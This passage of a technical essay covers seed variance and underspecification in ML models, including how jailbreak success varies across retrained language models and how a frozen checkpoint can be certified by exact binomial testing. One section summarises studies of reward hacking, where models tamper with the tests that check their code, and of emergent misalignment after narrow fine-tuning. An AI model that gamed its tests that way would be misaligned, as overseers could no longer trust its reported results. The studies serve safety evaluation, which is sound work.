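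In a second task, where the model works out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy was always between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found correlations of 0.31 to 0.55 across entirely different kinds of model. Someone who tested one run of each of two designs could therefore easily mistake the effect of the seed for a difference between the designs. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes an individual checkpoint, and that comparing architectures or algorithms requires several seeds.

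The pretraining seed also mattered. Models fine-tuned from the same BERT checkpoint tended to have similar gender correlations, especially in the pronoun task. A company that fine-tunes someone else's checkpoint therefore has only one sample from the original developer's pretraining procedure, and can't find out how unusual that sample is by varying only its own seeds.

Underspecification also occurs in very simple models. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Variants often come in highly correlated clusters, so researchers use just one from each cluster, and which one they pick makes little difference to accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues used data from British volunteers to build 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants. The scores performed about equally well on other British volunteers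 but varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between a score's performance on the two groups was 0.135. A score built with the standard selection method did slightly better than the others on British volunteers and no better on people from other backgrounds.

Finally, they trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, using five seeds for each of three network designs. To see whether the models relied on hospital routines instead of the patients' condition, they changed the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. All the models relied on routines, but to very different degrees. Two models that differed only in the seed each changed many of their decisions after this edit, mostly for different patients or at different times.

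### Removing test-set noise from the spread

A finite test set exaggerates the differences between models, since each model gets lucky on different examples. Jordan derived a way to remove this noise. Let $e_i$ be 1 if a randomly trained model fails on test example $i$ and 0 if it succeeds. The variance of the test error between runs splits into two sums:

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big[\frac1n\sum_i e_i\Big]=\frac1{n^2}\sum_i\operatorname{Var}(e_i)+\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i\ne j}\operatorname{Cov}(e_i,e_j)$$

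The variances in the first sum are there even if all the models are equally good, because an image that 40% of models get wrong adds some luck to every model's score. The covariances are different. If some models really are better than others, a model that succeeds on one image is more likely to succeed on the next, and the average covariance over random pairs of inputs is exactly the variance of the model risk $R_P(\hat f)$ between runs. Jordan therefore subtracts the first sum and rescales:

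$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\operatorname{Var}\Big[\frac1n\sum_i e_i\Big]-\frac1{n^2}\sum_i\operatorname{Var}(e_i)\right)$$

This is an unbiased estimate of the true variance between runs. For the CIFAR-10 networks in the first section, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and luck alone would have produced 0.145. Subtracting the square of the second from the square of the first and taking the root leaves about 0.03 points. The networks were almost equally good, so a developer who picked the best of them by test accuracy would have gained very little. When Jordan split the test set in half, the quarter of networks with the best scores on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

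Jordan then trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet and applied the same estimator to several test sets.

| Test data | True standard deviation between runs, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (the earlier networks) | 0.033 |
| ImageNet | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, a new test set meant to match the original | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, mostly artistic versions of the objects | 0.181 |
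| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings of the objects | 0.257 |

These results support D'Amour and colleagues. The true spread on sketches is about seven and a half times the spread on ordinary photographs, and the size of the test set can't explain it. Noise can't explain the 2.4-point spread on pixelated images either, because with 50,000 test images and an average accuracy of 19.7%, it could contribute at most 0.18 points. Both studies also found a spread of about 0.2 points on ObjectNet.

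In absolute terms, though, a spread of 0.257 points is small. If the accuracies follow a normal distribution, 99% of runs come within 0.7 points of the average on sketches. A buyer could therefore use another run's result to estimate a model's failure rate on sketches with little risk, but this isn't true for pixelated images. How much underspecification matters, if at all, depends on both the procedure and the stress test.

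Runs can also differ on familiar data if training is unstable. Jordan trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The true standard deviation between runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. D'Amour and colleagues also used the larger size, but this instability doesn't explain their results. For example, when judging whether one sentence follows from another, all 100 of their models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on standard test data but varied much more on most of the stress tests.

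### Evidence that points the other way

*WILDS* (2020) includes ten data sets with realistic shifts, such as tissue slides from a new hospital and wildlife photographs from new camera locations. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues didn't find a significantly larger spread between runs after the shift. The standard deviation averaged 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 on unshifted data. They suggest this may be because their training data came from several hospitals or locations, and because they chose their models with a validation set that was itself shifted.

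The average reported by Koh and colleagues leaves out the two data sets whose results look most like those of D'Amour and colleagues. On one, where models have to recognise toxic comments, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for average accuracy but 3.6 points for accuracy on the worst-served demographic group. Koh and colleagues excluded it because figures for small groups naturally vary more. That is reasonable, but someone who has promised to serve every group well would want to know how much of the 3.6 points is noise, and could use Jordan's estimator to find out.

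The comparison is also too rough to settle the question. Many of the standard deviations may come from as few as three runs, in which case the true value could plausibly be from half to six times the measured one. On several data sets, the "unshifted" results came from separate models that had also trained on data from the new source, whereas D'Amour and colleagues ran both tests on the same models. On the tissue slides, the runs weren't equally accurate even on familiar hospitals, where their accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.2 points, compared with 6.4 at the new hospital.

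*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) seems to contradict underspecification more directly. It plots accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on data like the training data for thousands of models, from nearest neighbours to large neural networks. With both axes rescaled in a standard way, the points often lay almost exactly on a line. A linear fit had an $R^2$ of 0.996 for 219 models tested on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, and 0.984 for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. Changing the training time, the hyperparameters or the amount of data moved models along the line but not away from it.

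Jordan used the same pair of ImageNet test sets and found an $R^2$ below 0.01 across the 1,000 runs. Both results can be right, because they concern different groups of models. The models that Miller and colleagues studied vary widely in accuracy, and a model that is much better on one test set is also much better on the other. Jordan's networks are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, so they differ too little in quality to produce a clear linear trend.

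Equally accurate models can also differ a lot under shift even when the line fits almost perfectly. With an $R^2$ of 0.99, the standard deviation of the distances from the line is one tenth of the standard deviation of shifted accuracy across all models. If shifted accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points across all models, it can still vary by about 1.5 points among models with the same familiar accuracy. The line can help someone choose between a weak model and a strong one, but it can't certify one checkpoint's shifted accuracy to within a point.

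Miller and colleagues also offer a theory of when to expect a line. Imagine two classes of inputs as round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, where each coordinate has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by $\alpha$ and the width of the clouds by $\gamma$, and it also moves the centres by a distance $\beta$ in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

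$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy})-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy})\right|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and does the stretching of the axes. With $\alpha/\gamma=0.7$ and a large $d$, a classifier with 95% accuracy on familiar data has about 87.5% on shifted data, whichever seed it came from.

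The probability is over the direction of the shift, while the classifier stays fixed. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one direction that matters to the classifier. The result therefore assumes that the shift is unrelated to the particular model. D'Amour and colleagues assumed the opposite when they analyzed simplified networks, choosing the shift to hurt one specific network. A developer has to decide which assumption is closer to the truth. New weather or a new camera is unlikely to cause a shift that hurts the model from one seed in particular, but an attacker with access to the checkpoint can search for such a shift.

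Accuracy before and after a shift doesn't always follow a line. On the tissue slides from WILDS, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals had accuracies at the new hospital ranging from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Much of this variation remained after Miller and colleagues averaged each kind of model over ten runs, so it came partly from differences between training procedures. The fit was also poor for CIFAR-10 images with random noise in every pixel, with an $R^2$ of only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as real images, which agrees with the theory.

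The main disagreement, between D'Amour and colleagues and WILDS, is therefore about how often a realistic shift makes runs differ more. More runs per data set would probably resolve it. Work on choosing models differs in emphasis. Miller and colleagues find that better accuracy on familiar data reliably brings better accuracy on many kinds of shifted data, while Teney and colleagues reply that nobody can count on this without further assumptions about the shift. Teney and colleagues' point matters more for a guarantee, because a trend that holds for most shifts can't rule out that the next hospital will be an exception like the one with the tissue slides.

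### Replications in 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent replication comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech model with two billion parameters to 460 hours of clearly read English, using six seeds. On held-out recordings of the same kind, the best and worst runs differed by 0.04 percentage points in word error rate, roughly the share of words the model gets wrong. On Common Voice, a collection with more varied speakers and recordings, they differed by 8.57 points. The run that did best on the held-out recordings did worst on Common Voice.

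All six runs started from the same weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the data and *dropout*, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Most of the spread remained with dropout turned off. The effect also appeared in a model with eight billion parameters, where three runs differed by 0.06 points on held-out data and 2.66 on Common Voice.

Ginjala and colleagues also checked that their test data wasn't too small. In their accent comparison, they increased the number of recordings from 2,333 to 8,998. The statistical uncertainty in each run's result shrank by a factor of nine, but the standard deviation between runs barely changed.

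In another data set, the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points across the six runs. The 95% interval for a single run, which accounts for the choice of recordings but not the seed, was 1.76 points wide. That interval is suitable for a company that deploys the checkpoint from that run, but a company that plans to retrain would badly underestimate how much the error rate could change if it relied on the same interval.

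More data doesn't always reduce the influence of the seed. In the speech experiments, going from 100 to 460 hours of clear speech increased the spread in the fairness measure by 37%, and going through the same recordings three times instead of once increased it by another 20%. Training on 960 hours that included more difficult speech reduced the seed's influence on most of the fairness measures. This is consistent with Koh and colleagues' suggestion that varied training data makes underspecification less of a problem, but the experiments couldn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

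Other recent studies are smaller or address related questions. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tests small classifiers meant to detect from a language model's internal activity whether its answer is wrong. With five seeds, results varied more under larger shifts, but all the seeds showed the same general pattern of decline. As with the pixelated images, most of the loss was common to all runs and the seed added some variation. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a far larger spread in the share of inputs on which a network is provably robust, with a standard deviation of 28.8 points over ten seeds.

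*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds a term for the random seed to the statistics researchers use in medical imaging. With this term, they need more evidence to claim that a new model beats an old one.

### When new seeds are too similar

The retraining test can miss underspecification if all the seeds lead to the same kind of solution. In the example of birds and cars, every run might rely on the background because it is easier to learn. The failure would then look structural, even though a model that recognises the objects would fit the training data just as well.

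Teney and colleagues therefore force the models to differ by training several at once and penalizing any two that respond to the same small changes in an input. A second penalty keeps the models sensitive to changes that occur in natural images, because otherwise they might differ only in how they treat meaningless specks. On a task of answering questions about pictures, this produced three models that gave the same answers to most training and validation questions but based them on different parts of the picture.

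They also propose a formal measure. Let $\mathcal H$ be all the models that a given network design can represent, and let $\mathcal H'$ be the largest subset whose members all have low training and validation error but nearly always disagree with each other on shifted data. The degree of underspecification is

$$\frac{\operatorname{vol}(\mathcal H')}{\operatorname{vol}(\mathcal H)}$$

Nobody can calculate these volumes for a large network, so in practice Teney and colleagues look at how many such models they can train.

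Training models to disagree shows which solutions the data leaves open, including some that the ordinary procedure might never return. This makes it a better way than retraining with new seeds to check whether the training data is sufficient for the job. But it doesn't show how likely the ordinary procedure is to return each solution, so it can't be used to estimate procedure risk. A developer who wants to know what next month's model will do should vary the seed and the data instead.

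If several models fit equally well, a developer may be able to add a requirement without losing accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the inputs of their kidney model, and the model predicted injuries on ordinary test data as well as before. For a structural failure such as the surgical ink, the same kind of change would have lowered the test score.

Another option is to train many models and keep the one that does best on a stress test. The winner's score is biased upward because the model was selected for it, so the developer needs fresh stress-test data to measure its performance. The selected model may also do better only on the kind of input in that test. Among Jordan's 1,000 networks, accuracy on sketches had an $R^2$ of 0.14 with accuracy on the artistic images, many of which look like sketches, but only 0.001 with accuracy on ObjectNet.

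## Language models trained more than once on the same data

A chatbot's behaviour depends on chance at three stages. In *pretraining*, the developer starts from random weights and trains a network to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, taken in random order. The result is a *base model*. In *post-training*, the developer trains the base model further to answer questions and refuse harmful requests. The order of the training examples is random too, and if the developer uses reinforcement learning, so are the answers the model learns from. Finally, the chatbot picks the words of each answer partly at random. A researcher who retrains with new seeds, as in the previous section, can repeat either of the first two stages, and what the results mean depends on which stage was repeated.

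### Separating the stages

A nested experiment is arranged like a family tree. The researcher pretrains several base models, post-trains each one several times, and collects several answers from every finished model. Let $F$ be the failure rate that a tester measures with one answer to each prompt on a fixed list, $b$ the base model and $p$ the post-training run. The law of total variance then gives three terms:

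$$\operatorname{Var}(F)=\operatorname{Var}_b\big(E[F\mid b]\big)+E_b\big[\operatorname{Var}_p(E[F\mid b,p])\big]+E_{b,p}\big[\operatorname{Var}(F\mid b,p)\big]$$

Variance in a language model's results comes from pretraining, post-training and sampling the answers. The sampling variance becomes negligible with enough answers per model. Half the average squared difference between the results of two post-trainings of the same base model then estimates the post-training variance. The same calculation for two models with different base models estimates the pretraining and post-training variance together, and subtracting the post-training estimate gives the pretraining variance.

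### 150 models and their refusals

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used this design to study refusals. They knew of no earlier study that had repeated a whole pretraining run to test whether the new model, after the same safety training, would fail on the same prompts.

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a published collection of base models in several sizes, and mainly used the models with one billion parameters. These cover 25 *data recipes*, each a set of text sources with rules for filtering and mixing them, with three pretraining seeds per recipe. They gave all 75 base models the same safety post-training with two seeds, which made 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 prompts 20 times each. The prompts were *jailbreaks*, written to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Another AI model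 classified each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. For every pair of models, they then correlated the two models' non-refusal rates across the prompts.

With only 20 answers per prompt, even two identical models wouldn't correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues therefore used a correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the two models' reliabilities, meaning how strongly each model's rates would correlate with its own rates from another 20 answers. To estimate reliability, they correlated the rates from a model's odd-numbered answers with those from its even-numbered ones. Each half has only ten answers, so they adjusted this correlation $h$ to $2h/(1+h)$. For example, if the halves correlate at 0.90, the reliability is 0.947. Two such models with a raw correlation of 0.77 have a corrected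 correlation of 0.81.

| | Same pretraining run, different post-training seed | Same data recipe, different pretraining run | Different data recipe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected correlation | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Second model's failure rate on the first model's worst tenth of prompts, relative to the first model's | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| Chance that a prompt that defeats the first model at least nine times in ten does the same to the second | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
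| Chance that a lead of 10–20 points between two attack templates reverses on the second model | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

Repeating the pretraining accounts for most of the drop in correlation, and changing the data too lowers the correlation only slightly more. The three correlations were in the same order for all 25 recipes.

The second line of the table shows that a model from a new pretraining run fails 93% as often as the first on the prompts that worked best against the first, so a developer who finds a serious weakness in one run should expect to find much of it in the next. Some prompts defeat nearly every model and some defeat almost none, which makes any two models look alike. On a subset of 1,212 prompts that combine 91 templates with 300 requests, Chang and colleagues removed the average effect of each template and each request. The gap between the first two kinds of pair then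 grew from 0.21 to 0.525.

The exact ranking of attacks carries over much less well. The template that worked best on one model was still the best in 67% of pairs after a new post-training seed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. The pattern of failures is also distinctive enough to identify which pretraining run a model came from. Chang and colleagues used the non-refusal rates of models with the second post-training seed to match each one to its pretraining run, and chose the correct run out of 75 every time. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, they were still right 98% of the time.

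### How often models fail and which prompts they fail on

The data recipe matters much more for the average failure rate. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of its variance to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. In the grid of models and inputs, the data strongly influences how many failures a row contains, while the pretraining run has more influence on where in the row they are. Two models trained on the same data could both fail on 30% of prompts but fail on many different ones.

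These percentages are imprecise. The 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. The share also depends on which recipes the researchers compare, and it would be close to zero for 25 nearly identical recipes.

Still, they show which repetitions are worth running. If the total variance between models is 100 units, a single model's failure rate varies around its recipe's average with a variance of $32+19=51$, of which 32 comes from pretraining and 19 from post-training. Post-training the same base model a second time and averaging the two rates reduces this only to 41.5, and no number of further post-trainings can reduce it below 32. Averaging the rates of two models that were pretrained separately and post-trained once each reduces it to 25.5.

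Comparing two data recipes by testing one model from each gives the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe. The standard error from using one model is 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the 3.5-point standard deviation between the recipes' averages.

### Running the same seed twice

Chang and colleagues also pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed, with bitwise identical starting weights and the same data order. The average correlation between the copies was 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds than to the 0.985 for two post-trainings of one base model with this recipe. If the seed determined the model, the correlation should have been about 0.985.

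The cause is probably the way graphics processors add numbers. They round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order varies from run to run. In a separate check, repeated runs differed by a few parts in a million after the first training step and by about 2% after 100 steps. At the end of the full training run, the first copy's weights were 94% as far from the original's as the weights of a model trained with a different seed. This agrees with Jordan's result for a tiny change to one starting weight.

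They also trained one model that shared only the starting weights with the original and another that shared only the data order. Neither kind of sharing detectably increased the correlation.

The $\xi$ in the formulas for procedure risk therefore has to include the hardware's rounding as well as the seed. A developer who has lost a certified checkpoint can't recreate it from the code, data and seed unless they also forced the software to do every calculation in the same order, so a buyer's certificate applies to the saved weights. However, the rerun experiment used only one base model, and its intervals cover only the variation from using other prompts.

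### How far the refusal results generalise

All 150 models have one billion parameters, far fewer than commercial chatbots have. The gap between the first two kinds of pair was 0.204 for models with 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. These figures come from one recipe and show no clear trend to extrapolate to a model hundreds of times larger.

The models also all had the same family of post-training, Tülu 3 without its reinforcement learning stage. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples with other public ones for three base models, and the gap barely changed (0.178 instead of 0.175). But the post-training seed in their experiment changed only the order of the examples. If a company changes the examples themselves or adds reinforcement learning, two post-trainings of one base model may differ much more than they did in this experiment, where the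 figure was 0.984.

The automatic judge is a weaker part of the study. It missed many refusals and put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, which an audit reduced to 27.8%. Spearman's correction doesn't fix these errors, because a judge may make the same mistake on two similar answers and so make related models look more alike than they are. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. On the human labels, the gap between the two kinds of pair was 0.156, compared with 0.203 for the judge on the same answers. The 95% interval for the human figure is 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. The study also measured only whether models refused, not whether their answers gave useful help with something harmful.

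### Repeated pretraining without safety training

*PolyPythias* reports fifty pretraining runs. For each model size, accuracy on standard benchmarks was generally consistent across seeds. Only two of the fifty runs were flagged as outliers, meaning that their accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were among the ten runs of the largest size, 410 million parameters.

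The two studies mostly agree when one compares the same quantities. Average accuracy is like a row average. *PolyPythias* also measured whether models with different seeds gave the same answer to each question, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It settled at about 0.5, so models with similar scores still gave different answers to many questions, as with the jailbreaks. The models in *PolyPythias* had no safety training, so the study can't show how refusals vary.

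Two outliers in fifty runs are compatible with a true outlier rate from 0.5% to 14%. Both outliers had sudden spikes in training loss, though, which a developer would notice without further tests. The differences that Chang and colleagues found between pretraining runs are harder to catch, because someone with a single run has nothing to compare it with.

A few researchers have repeated the pretraining of larger models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results for a three-billion-parameter model trained with three seeds. The average benchmark score varied only from 54.0 to 54.5. But on a test of grammar, the effect of the training method under study varied from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single seed could have shown either a gain or a loss. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) used ten seven-billion-parameter models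 pretrained on the same data mixture to measure noise in benchmarks, but didn't examine safety.

Larger models trained with different seeds may be more alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The probabilities diverged sharply partway through training, then slowly became more similar again in larger models but not in smaller ones. Agreement was better on frequent words than on rare ones, so the improvement may not extend to unusual prompts such as jailbreaks. The 0.811 is best read as a result about small models until somebody repeats the experiment on refusals with larger ones.

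### Fine-tuning seeds and sampled answers

Many companies fine-tune an existing chatbot on their own examples, which can make it less likely to refuse unsafe requests even if the examples are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much this effect depends on the random seed. They fine-tuned two models, with one and seven billion parameters, on two harmless sets of instructions, using five seeds for each combination. They gave each model 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled.

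Fine-tuning substantially increased this number in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests fulfilled was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Part of this gap is due to luck on individual requests. Among five equally safe models, chance alone could typically produce a gap of up to about 4.6 points between the best and the worst, and Fraser and colleagues chose the largest gap from many comparisons. Luck probably doesn't explain all nine points, but the typical difference between seeds is smaller.

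The last source of randomness remains even if the developer never retrains. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four chatbots with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each chatbot answered every prompt 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four settings of *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of words is. An AI judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the chatbot, 18–28% of prompts had answers with different labels.

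At temperature zero, the chatbot always picks the most probable word, so all five answers should be the same. But 5–12% of prompts still got more than one label. Larsen attributes this to rounding on the graphics processors and to inconsistent judging.

The 18–28% includes every prompt for which even one of the 20 answers got a different label, so it would rise with more answers. It isn't a failure rate, and many of the changes were between refusing and partly complying. The instability also varied greatly by topic. For one chatbot, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label on 89% of the copyright requests, but this happened on none of the 15 prompts about self-harm.

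Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is unreliable, which is true for claims about a particular prompt. A prompt that gets a harmful answer 5% of the time passes a single test 95% of the time and passes all of 20 tests 36% of the time. For the average failure rate, one answer to each of many prompts is enough, because model risk already averages over the random choice of words. A tester who wants that average and can run only a limited number of tests usually learns more from new prompts than from repeating old ones.

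### Reward hacking and emergent misalignment

In 2026, several groups repeated training runs to study more serious kinds of misbehaviour. One is *reward hacking*, where a model in reinforcement learning gets the reward without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that check its code.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained models on programming problems with a known loophole and tried to predict when the models would start exploiting it. They defined the onset as the first training step at which at least half the sampled answers exploited the loophole. They trained a model with four billion parameters ten times with each of eight procedures. When they used the median onset in five of the runs to predict the median in the other five, the error was 24% on average and 45% for the worst procedure. Even five full runs therefore give a developer only a rough idea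 of how long it is safe to train.

Deng and colleagues got a better prediction with less compute by fitting a simple statistical simulator to ten runs of a much smaller model. Its predicted medians were off by 11%. For the 20th percentile, which matters more to someone who wants to stop training before hacking starts in most runs, the simulator was about as accurate as the five real runs. The simulator needs a record of hacking in the same environment, so it can't predict hacking that uses a loophole nobody has found.

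The second kind is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each. The largest had 671 billion parameters, far more than any model in the pretraining studies. Two models became clearly misaligned with both seeds, and three others with only one.

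The seed may matter less than the three mixed results suggest. In one of them, the two runs had misalignment scores of 1.34 and 2.29 on a ten-point scale, and only the second was statistically significant. That doesn't show that the runs really differed.

Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping fine-tuning before misalignment appears, which usually reduces task performance only slightly. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was at step 24 of 40 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. A developer who chose the stopping point from the first run and used it for the second would have ended up with a misaligned model, so each run needs to be tested separately.

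In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied both problems together in a model with 70 billion parameters. They first trained it on invented documents that described reward hacking as acceptable, hoping that learning to hack would then not lead to wider misbehaviour. The documents instead increased misalignment. Scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them.

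The error bars in their main chart are based on all the test answers pooled, which they warn in the appendix can understate the variation between runs. They therefore repeated the analysis with one score per run. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, and the actual division was the most extreme, which gives the smallest possible p-value for this test, 1/126, or about 0.008. But all four runs with the documents appear to have started from the same document-trained model, so the test doesn't account for chance variation in that earlier stage of training.

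Some results depend so much on the run that one seed would have been misleading. *Why2Speak* (2026) measures how much a model's actions depend on its written reasoning. Three runs that rewarded only accuracy scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each score was statistically significant within its own run, but their signs differed. Stability in one behaviour is also poor evidence of stability in another. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that three runs of the same fine-tuning always produced reasoning in Greek, as intended, but the share of answers without the required final line ranged from 3% to 41%.

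*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) mainly reports how often consistency training reduced misalignment, because the standard deviation of the effects over 602 runs was often larger than their average. The study used five seeds for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters but could run only one for those with 70 billion.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task, looking for a model that fitted the training data equally well but was clearly better aligned in general. They didn't find a convincing one. The misalignment in that case looks more like a structural failure, and trying more seeds would be a poor way to avoid it.

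### What another pretraining run costs

Each rerun of a one-billion-parameter model took Chang and colleagues about 745 hours of time on H200 graphics processors, or four days on a machine with eight of them. Post-training took only about 30 hours. Combined with their variance estimates, these costs suggest how to divide a budget when the goal is to estimate a recipe's average failure rate. The best number of post-trainings per pretraining run is

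$$k=\sqrt{\frac{745}{30}\times\frac{19}{32}}\approx 3.8$$

so about four. More than that would be a waste, because the money would do more good in another pretraining run.

For a model of this size, the 59 runs needed to rule out a 5% share of bad runs would take about 1,800 processor-hours if only the post-training varies, and about 46,000 if the pretraining varies too. Chang and colleagues estimate that a single pretraining run of a seven-billion-parameter model takes about 15,000 processor-hours on older A100s, so 59 runs would take nearly 900,000.

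Repeated training is prohibitively expensive for the largest models. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimate that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run for leading models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which tracks estimates up to July 2026, puts the cost of the most expensive run at hundreds of millions of dollars. At $200 million each, 59 runs would cost about $12 billion. A developer with only one pretraining run can still measure the variance from post-training and sampling, but estimating the variance from pretraining takes at least two runs.

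## Certifying one frozen checkpoint by testing

A developer who can afford only one pretraining run can still get a strong guarantee for the model it produced. The run is over, so the only chance left is in the inputs and, for a chatbot, in the choice of words. A few thousand independent tests can then show that the model rarely fails on a stated kind of input, whatever its size and however the developer trained it. The tester needs to:

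1. Freeze the weights, and record what identifies them and the system around them.
2. Name the distribution of inputs, such as the X-rays that four clinics took in October.
3. Define failure clearly enough that two people who see the same output would agree.
4. Draw test inputs independently from that distribution, leaving out anything the developer used to train or choose the model.
5. Count the failures and compute an exact upper limit on the failure rate.
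6. State the result in one sentence that names what is random.

A guarantee for one frozen checkpoint might be: "With 95% confidence over the random draw of 2,995 test X-rays, checkpoint 7f3a, running in version 2.1 of our software, misreads fewer than 0.1% of X-rays drawn from those our four clinics took in October." The 95% refers to the random draw of the test set, and the 0.1% refers to the draw of the next X-ray. The guarantee doesn't mention the training data or seed because both are fixed.

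### What to freeze

A product name doesn't identify a checkpoint. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), ChatGPT switched to a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August while the company's coding tool, Codex, kept using the July version under the same name. A cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file of weights, is a safer identifier because changing a single weight changes the hash.

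Even when two models have the same weights, a failure rate measured on one may be wrong for the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Their successors, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), also share one model and have an optional fast mode, so a certificate should state which mode the tester used.

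Instructions and settings can matter as much as safeguards. In an automated audit reported in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the model cooperated with misuse in 18% of scenarios where it acted as an agent. This rose to 32% with a changed system prompt, the standing instructions a company puts before every conversation. Fraser and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models they tested fulfil more unsafe requests on average, but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

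The tester should also record the test configuration. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) corrects the model's scores on a health benchmark because the company had misconfigured the original evaluation.

### The exact binomial bound

If the model's failure rate is $R$, the number of failures in $n$ independent tests follows a binomial distribution. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson showed in 1934 how to turn an observed count $k$ into an upper limit $U$ by solving

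$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^i(1-U)^{n-i}=\delta$$

If the failure rate were above $U$, the probability of $k$ or fewer failures would be below $\delta$. Therefore $U$ falls below the true rate in at most a fraction $\delta$ of test sets, whatever the true rate is.

With no failures, the equation reduces to $(1-U)^n=\delta$. This gave the 29 tests for a 10% limit, and it gives 2,995 for a 0.1% limit. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 million tests for the 0.1% limit.

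| Failures observed | Tests needed to show a rate below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 47,437 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 62,956 |
| 3 | 773 | 7,752 | 77,535 |

These figures are one-sided 95% upper limits. Statistical software often returns a two-sided 95% interval instead, which allows only a 2.5% chance that the upper end falls below the true failure rate. For 2,995 tests without a failure, the upper end of that interval is 0.123%.

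A good model can easily fail a strict test. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 tests without a failure. If the tester plans 7,752 tests and allows up to three failures, its chance of passing rises to 46%. To have a 95% chance of passing the test with no failures allowed, a model needs a true failure rate of about one in 58,000, far below the limit.

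The tester has to choose the number of tests in advance. Suppose the tester starts with 2,995 and, after seeing one failure, extends the test to 4,742, where the table allows one failure. A model that fails on exactly 0.1% of inputs would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. A further extension to 6,294 would raise this to 9.4%.

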